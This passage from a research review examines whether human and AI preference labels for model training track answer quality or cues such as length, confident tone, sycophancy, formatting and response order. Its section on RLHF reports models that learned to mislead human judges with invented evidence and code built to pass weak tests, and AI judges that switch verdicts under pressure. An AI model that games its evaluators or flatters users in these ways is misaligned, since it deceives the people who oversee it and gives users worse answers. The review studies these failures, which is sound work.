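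The evidence that tone affects human judgments comes from the errors that crowdworkers missed. Overall quality scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness, but this is weaker evidence, since an answer may seem more assertive because it is good.

The same paper contains some clear evidence that quality matters. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text false. The obvious fault seems to have affected how they judged the answer's other qualities.

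*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the wording and length of explanations for a model's answers. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was worded with more certainty. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. This fits better with people using length as a cue than with their finding useful information in the extra words. The study measured confidence in single answers rather than choices between two, but a labeller who trusts the longer of two explanations more will presumably tend to choose it.

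Tone can also help people tell correct work from wrong work. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a worker placing puzzle pieces on someone else's instructions, and rated how likely each placement was to be correct, from 0 to 100. With generic messages, they rated correct and wrong placements almost the same. With hedged messages, they rated correct placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones, about the same gap as when they could see the board (26.6). With messages that described the placement without hedging, the gap was 16.8 points. Hedging also lowered the average rating, from 77.6 with generic messages to 56.1.

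Responding to a confident tone is sometimes reasonable. If a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, its tone is evidence about correctness, and a labeller who can't check the answer should use it. Relying on tone leads to errors when a model sounds equally sure of everything. In the exploratory "self-hedged" condition, people thought the worker sounded about as unsure as in the hedged condition, but the difference between correct and wrong placements was only 8.8 points.

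### Agreement and formatting

Taking the user's side is another feature that people can notice without working out whether the answer is right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on its effect. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either supported the narrator or agreed with Reddit, and rated it from the narrator's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality.

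People in the first experiment preferred advice that was worse by Reddit's standard. But the sycophantic responses differed in more than their verdict, since they were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective. People looking for comfort may also count support as part of a good response, though those looking for an outside opinion should not.

Cheng and colleagues compared ratings from different people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), each of 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. This choice is closer to a preference label. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

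Making a model more agreeable doesn't always raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also rated the objective version lower for satisfaction than the other three. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks.

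One explanation is that people dislike being challenged more than they enjoy being flattered. If so, a single weight on agreement would describe their choices badly, because agreement would matter a lot up to the usual level and hardly at all beyond it. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone. In separate benchmark tests, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7% after repeated pressure from a simulated user. The people in the experiment weren't discussing those questions, so their ratings don't show that they would choose a false answer over a true one.

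There is less experimental evidence on formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses in which one response used markdown formatting such as headings, bullets and bold text. They chose the formatted response in 57% of their 60 verdicts. The margin of error would be about 13 points even if the verdicts were independent, so the result is consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong one.

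### When wrong answers become more convincing

Developers train models on human approval, so a weakness in human judgment can change the answers that people later judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known answers. The researchers trained models with rewards based on human judgments or, for programming, on an imitation of those judgments. People then judged whether answers from before and after the training were correct.

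The share of answers that people accepted rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
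| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges took the work seriously. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and paid them twice as much for a correct judgment. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Ten students judged the programs. They could run the code and write their own tests, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds) than on programs from before the training (540 seconds). But three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

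Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models' answers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the misleading answers.

Many features changed at once, so the experiment can't show which one caused the effect. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that people tended to write. These are not surface features like length or bold text, because a person has to read an argument to be convinced by it. The labelling mistakes they cause still violate the assumption that errors are random, and controlling for length, formatting and tone would not remove them.

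### Does expertise help?

*Search Arena* and *SciArena* suggested that researchers are more careful about citations than the public, but the two groups judged different answers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same kinds of pairs, each with one passage by a human and one by an AI model. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers favoured the AI passages for writing quality.

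The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could mean that training helps people recognise good writing, or that it teaches them the same taste.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) makes it a little clearer what the trained readers were noticing. With ordinary prompting, expert and lay preferences on writing quality differed by 38.7 percentage points. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on a particular author's work, the difference shrank to 6.7 points, mostly because the experts' preferences shifted toward the AI text. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornamental phrases by which experts had recognised AI writing. Clichés are real faults, so the experts may have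 been responding to quality, but they may also have marked passages down because the clichés suggested that a machine wrote them.

In JudgmentBench, lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-level draft about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more chose it only 55.7% of the time. The original comparisons can't show which group judged better, because the higher-level draft was nearly always the longer one and the senior lawyers may simply have cared less about length. There were also only seven senior lawyers.

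Even experts often misjudge purely factual claims. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with PhD-level expertise checked claims in AI-written reports, and their accuracy on claims with known answers was 60.8%. They had proposed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published, had picked the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They had selected important and risky claims, so their accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary ones. But a preference label on a long technical report can depend on dozens of claims that the labeller has not checked.

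### Time, pay and tools

More time should help labellers check answers, but the evidence is mostly correlational. In JudgmentBench, slower evaluations matched the intended order 70.8% of the time and faster ones 64.9%, though it is unclear whether this reflects quality or length. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time spent checking facts had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.099), but the correlation was −0.539 when people saw an AI explanation. People probably spend longer on claims they find difficult, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. Researchers would have to assign time limits at random to measure that benefit.

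*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected AI-generated labels. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more, and those who viewed it more favourably left more errors uncorrected.

Giving raters tools has had clearer effects. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Without help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, so the truth of a sentence had a large effect on their verdicts. The study then gave separate groups different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, and focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Unassisted raters got 69.3% of these right. Raters given search results with selected quotations got 73.3% right, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help.

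Showing raters quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on sentences it had judged correctly. But raters also moved toward the verdict when it was mistaken, which made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters on those sentences.

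In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and showing quotations from sources no longer helped. Showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave tools to AI annotators. On long factual responses, the AI annotators agreed with the known answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may have affected the humans. It also cites the finding by Hosking and colleagues that errors are harder to notice in assertive answers. An annotator with a search engine can check a date or a quotation, but one with 20 claims to check in a few minutes will have to accept most of them unchecked.

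## Can people say why they preferred a response?

People can sincerely give a reason that didn't cause their choice. Asking labellers whether they chose an answer for its accuracy or its length is therefore the simplest way to test the labelling assumption, but not a reliable one. In the DSArena study, for example, voters most often said that they chose a report because it was more complete, but something else may have caused their choice.

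### Inferring quality from cues

A labeller can see how long an answer is, but usually has to infer whether it is accurate. Psychologists describe this kind of inference with the lens model of judgement. Someone buying a melon can't see whether it is ripe, so they go by cues such as colour and smell. They judge well if they rely most on the cues that best predict ripeness. Similarly, a labeller who can't check an answer may judge its accuracy by its length, citations or confident tone, as well as by any facts they know.

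Researchers can use many of a person's judgements to estimate how much the person relies on each cue, then compare the estimates with what the person says they rely on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises this research as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own judgements.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

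According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, so their explanation is right if the real cause is plausible. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, including the applicant's academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee. Participants rated the applicant and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. The correlation between these reports and the actual effects was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence and −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Other people, who only guessed how such details would affect them, did just as well on intelligence (0.98) and no better on liking, so participants could have made even the accurate reports without introspection.

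Accuracy is one of the most plausible reasons for preferring an answer, so if Nisbett and Wilson are right, labellers will mention it whether or not it caused their choice.

The original studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the people in the shop may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is only about the process. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't make labellers' reasons better evidence for the labelling assumption, which is about causes.

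Newer experiments are a more serious challenge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, each between two homes or two films that differed on nine listed attributes, such as size or quality of plot. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate guesses, were clearly worse at guessing the weights. The choosers evidently knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer.

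But Morris and colleagues gave people the attributes directly, such as the size of a home, whereas labellers have to work out which answer is accurate. Labellers might correctly report that they gave accuracy the most weight, without realising that length affected which answer seemed accurate.

### The halo effect

People's overall impression can also change how they judge particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students an interview with a Belgian college teacher, who acted warm in one version and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched without sound and rated his appearance about the same in both versions, so the difference came from what he said.

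Most students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact liking him less had made them rate those traits lower.

Labellers who like an answer for its layout may then rate it as more accurate. The same effect could also explain why crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual. If researchers collect accuracy ratings after labellers choose, a high rating may be a result of the preference rather than its cause.

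### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice with features that only the substituted face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work experimentally.

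Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. They reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Wu also classified what the justifications referred to:

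| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is the wrong response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One worker chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The worker then saw the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

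The 91% figure overstates how poor people's reasons were. Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly supported the rejected response, and a third still fitted the response the worker had actually chosen.

People may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs while a camera measured their pupils. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time, or 92.1% including those they correctly identified afterwards. Their pupils also widened after swaps that they didn't report at the time. Some thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never objected during the experiment, eight said that they had given reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen, so they made up reasons even though they weren't blind to their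 choices. In Wu's experiment, 40% of people showed some awareness of the swaps.

Wu's workers may also have had weak preferences. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, and someone who sees little difference between two responses can easily defend either. Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the swaps can't have affected those choices. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong or how many depend on surface features, but it does show that a justification written after a choice is weak evidence of what caused the choice.

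### AI judges and their reasons

Wu also tested 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 as AI judges. Each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly and falsely told the model that it had preferred the other response, and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then described it as focused, clear and relevant after the false statement.

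The models could reject the false statement by rereading their earlier answer, without any insight into their own judgement. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, four of the 15 models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still almost always rejected the statement.

Pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models given this version had a median rate of giving in of 91.4%. An AI judge may therefore identify its original choice correctly and still argue for the other response. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of models' ability to explain their decisions, and cites earlier work in which models trained to predict their own answers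 did so better than other models could.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of its existing labels. Wu chose the swap rates and did not use the 50 workers' labels. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

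The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why. Suppose labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. If someone randomly swaps 20% of the labels, the better response wins $0.8 \times 73\% + 0.2 \times 27\% = 64\%$ of the time, and the difference falls to 0.57. The better response still scores higher, so with enough data the reward model will rank the two correctly.

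Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a model trained on the original labels. Selecting with the reward model trained on unswapped labels raised this score by 0.335. Selecting with the one trained on half-swapped labels did not raise it, although the scores that reward model gave the chosen responses kept rising as it had more to choose from.

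Random swaps are random error, which the labelling assumption allows. Wu also swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, where people are presumably least certain. This did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest difference. But reversing every close label is an extreme assumption, and no one has shown that choice blindness does this to real labels.

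Reward models can be misleading evidence of what labellers like. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information about people's preferences, but the smaller model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. That correlation must have come from the model or its training, not from the labellers.

### What people value and what they reward

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to compare what people say they value with how they rate responses. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several attributes, such as whether responses are "factual and informative". They then had a median of six conversations each. Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants rated their favourite of the opening answers on seven attributes and said how much each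 attribute had mattered to their choice.

Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the 29,347 responses, and compared responses to the same prompt while controlling for the model and the position on the screen. These are the changes in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in some of the features:

| Feature | Change in rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
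| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest coefficient, although the survey had no question about it. But the median response had only 57 words, so many of the longer ones probably contained something useful that the shorter ones lacked. The measures of quality were also crude. Relevance was the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, and nobody checked whether the responses were correct.

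People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09. The text measure meant to capture this attribute, which counted numbers and capitalised words, had a coefficient of only 0.01. Length may have made answers seem more factual than they were. It may also have made them more informative, in which case the perception was partly right.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more. They found no such link when they used the text measures. Rating an attribute one standard deviation higher in importance raised the weight of its text measure by only 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08. The increase was 0.93 points when they instead used how *other* participants perceived each model on that attribute. People who said they valued factual answers gave higher ratings to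 models that others found factual.

This result suggests that people's stated priorities are not pure invention. It was still 0.29 after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of each model's general reputation for quality, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. But it shows only that people reward what others also perceive as factual. If long answers seem more factual to everyone, that shared perception partly reflects length.

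Some people know that they care about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. These people's preference for a certain length was at least partly deliberate, so it is harder to dismiss as a bias.

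The reasons people gave for particular choices closely followed their perceptions of the responses. A reason such as "I chose this response because it was factual" had a standardised coefficient of 0.55 on how factual the person found the response, and only 0.026 on how much longer it was than the others. But people reported both the reason and the perception after the conversation, about a response they had already chosen, so a halo effect could produce the same agreement.

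### Invented reasons or honest impressions?

These findings could mean that labellers choose first and invent a plausible reason afterwards, or that they honestly report an impression of quality that surface features helped to create.

People clearly invent some reasons, such as the praise for the answer that called Lucifer a planet. But invention doesn't explain why people's priorities match their ratings of models, or why many of Wu's workers described the response they had really chosen. Surface features also seem to change the impressions of people who aren't defending a choice. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, crowdworkers who didn't give the overall scores still missed more errors in assertive answers. People also became more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. Honest but mistaken impressions therefore probably explain a good part of the effect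 of surface features, though nobody has measured how much.

Honest reasons don't save the labelling assumption. Let $c = 1$ if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $n = 1$ if it is long and 0 if it is short. Suppose a labeller cares only about accuracy, but long answers seem more accurate to them, so that their impression of an answer's accuracy is

$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5\,n.$$

If their log-odds of preferring the first answer are twice the difference in this impression, then

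$$2(\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2) = 2(c_1 - c_2) + (n_1 - n_2).$$

This is the toy labeller with a weight of 2 on correctness and 1 on length. The labeller can truthfully say "I chose the answer that seemed more accurate", but padding an answer still raises its chance of winning without changing its true quality, so the assumption is false.

The assumption that quality causes the labels holds for this labeller if we take it to mean *perceived* quality, since length makes no difference once we know $\hat{c}$. But a reward model trained on these labels would learn to reward answers for seeming accurate, and adding the labeller's stated reasons to the training data wouldn't correct this.

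For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use labellers' own accuracy ratings as a control when they estimate the effect of length. For this labeller, the regression would find no effect of length, because the accuracy ratings already include it. Researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the labeller's impression.

Relying on length may even be reasonable for someone who cares only about accuracy. In the earlier example, a model's correct answers are long 80% of the time and its wrong answers are long 20% of the time. If exactly one of two answers is correct and exactly one is long, the odds are 16 to 1 that the long one is correct. If a labeller then checks the answers with a method that is right 80% of the time regardless of length, and the check favours the short answer, the odds are still 4 to 1 that the long one is correct.

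Such labellers already care only about accuracy, so telling them to care more about it would not help. They need a better way to check answers, such as the source quotations that made raters more accurate in the study by Jain and colleagues.

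## Do AI judges respond to quality or to surface features?

Length and tone may sway an AI judge just as they sway people. The effect is easier to measure in an AI judge because researchers can rerun the same judge with one thing changed.

### How a language model produces labels

UltraFeedback, the data set that Srivastava and colleagues used to train CROME, is a typical example. Its developers collected about 64,000 prompts and gave each one to four language models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written scale and giving reasons. To get a preference label, developers usually average each response's four scores, label the one with the highest average as preferred, and pick one of the others as rejected.

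For example, a response with scores of 5, 4, 5 and 4 (average 4.5) beats one with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 5 (average 4.25). Although this calculation uses only the four named attributes, the labels may still violate the labelling assumption, because GPT-4 scored truthfulness by how truthful a response seemed, usually without a reference answer to compare it with. If long responses seemed more truthful, length caused some of the labels by raising truthfulness scores.

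Researchers can test whether surface features affect an AI judge's labels by having it label a pair of responses and then a slightly altered version of the same pair. The first label doesn't influence the second, because a language model keeps no memory between separate requests. A person would remember the first pair, so with people researchers usually have to compare averages across different labellers.

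An AI judge may still change its verdict because of some other difference in the altered text. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends checking whether a change has a larger effect than harmless rewording. If adding bold text reverses 12% of a judge's verdicts, but harmless rewording reverses 9%, most of the 12% probably has little to do with the bold text.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people, AI judges and reward models on the same pairs of responses. In each pair, one response had been altered to exaggerate its length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Each feature had 100 pairs. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy prompts expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness prompts asked about research on language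 processing. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which needed specialist knowledge, and three crowdworkers judged each of the other pairs.

The AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. They also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

The four reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. Across all five features, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's labels and +0.36 with a reward model's.

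On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Not all of these disagreements are model errors, because people also disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured human agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Three people tossing coins would average $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$, while the human annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People could also call a tie, which lowers the score expected from guessing, but the majority verdict on these two features is still clearly too unreliable to judge models on single pairs. The overall rates at which people and models chose the exaggerated version are more informative.

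Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. They treat these as human labels, although language models helped construct some of the datasets, such as OffsetBias. Other differences between the responses could explain both figures. The slight advantage for jargon may have trained the reward models not to penalize it, although people disliked it in the controlled pairs.

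The researchers then retrained the reward models on edited pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and kept that response labeled as the loser. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both increases are within the margin of error.

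In these new pairs, the response with the feature always loses, so a reward model can learn to penalise the feature even where people like it. In the results for length, the retrained models chose the longer response 15 points less often than before, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3 points. Their overall rate of choosing the longer response moved closer to people's, but they often still chose it in different pairs.

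### Newer judges and correct answers

The strongest evidence that AI judges respond to quality comes from questions with known answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct verdicts, and MT-Bench, which has human votes. It also presented MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from 50%.

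| Judge | Correct on JudgeBench | Agrees with people on MT-Bench | Position bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 84.1% | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 81.0% | 19.2 |

The best judges almost always chose the correct response. If length or style had revealed which response was correct, the weaker judges would probably have done well too, so correctness must have had a large effect on the best judges' verdicts. Yet the stronger and weaker judges agreed with human votes at almost the same rate. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but was wrong on a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

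A judge can be very good at recognising correct answers and still be biased toward length. Suppose two judges both give length a weight of 1, but one gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and the other 3.2. When the responses are equally long, the first judge picks the correct one 67% of the time and the second 96%, close to the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Choice | Weight 0.7 on correctness | Weight 3.2 on correctness |
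|---|---|---|
| Correct and short over wrong and long | 43% | 90% |
| The longer of two equally correct responses | 73% | 73% |

The better judge rarely chooses an incorrect response because of its length, but length affects its choice between two correct responses as much as it affects the weaker judge's. Many preference labels concern advice or writing, where neither response is simply wrong, and a high score on JudgeBench is weak evidence of how a judge decides those.

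Judges that can't check an answer may rely heavily on cues such as how informative it is. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges compared answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges picked the correct answer more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently been choosing the more informative answer without checking it against the image.

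### The order of the responses

Swapping the order of two responses leaves their text unchanged, so any change in the verdict must come from the order or from randomness in the judge. Norman and colleagues found that position bias varied widely between judges, even within one model family. It was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave highly consistent verdicts when a question was repeated, so repeating it in the same order would not have revealed the bias.

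A judge may show little position bias on one task and much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which Haiku's verdict depended on their order. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one data set.

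Reasoning before answering may reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost immune to it when it reasoned first, but the tasks were multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. When DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as a judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, it had a bias of 9.4 points. They had predicted a bias of less than 5 points for three reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that low.

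Order seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which response is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. The judges were correct on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the responses didn't change the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, about what guessing would give.

Position bias undermines the labelling assumption much less than length bias would, as long as the order is random. It makes the labels noisier but doesn't skew them toward long or formatted responses. For example, a judge with a weight of 2 on quality and 1 on coming first picks the better response 84% of the time, compared with 88% without position bias. Developers can reduce the noise by asking in both orders and discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts.

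### Length and formatting

Norman and colleagues call length bias small because the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they measured it on existing MT-Bench pairs, where a preference for detail and a dislike of padding could cancel out.

*Judging the Judges* tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 more directly. It used 50 pairs in which one response was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length, with text meant to add nothing of value. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer response than the shorter one, and gives similar figures for pairs that differed in markdown formatting.

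| Judge | Longer response | Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

All five judges preferred a complete response to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore favoured longer responses when the length added content and slightly penalised them when it didn't, as a judge of quality should. But it also strongly favoured markdown, so a judge that doesn't favour length for its own sake may still favour other surface features. The samples are small, and a model wrote the expanded responses, so some may have added useful detail.

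Two people and five AI judges each compared 30 of the formatting pairs. The people chose markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. But the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked structure much more than these two did.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, examined length preference in unaltered responses. When people called a pair a tie but the judge chose one, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A human tie is only rough evidence that the two responses were equally good, because people may have missed a real advantage of the longer one. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses considerably more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. In Hou and colleagues' data on citations, a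 Skywork model showed no length bias, but the other three AI judges did.

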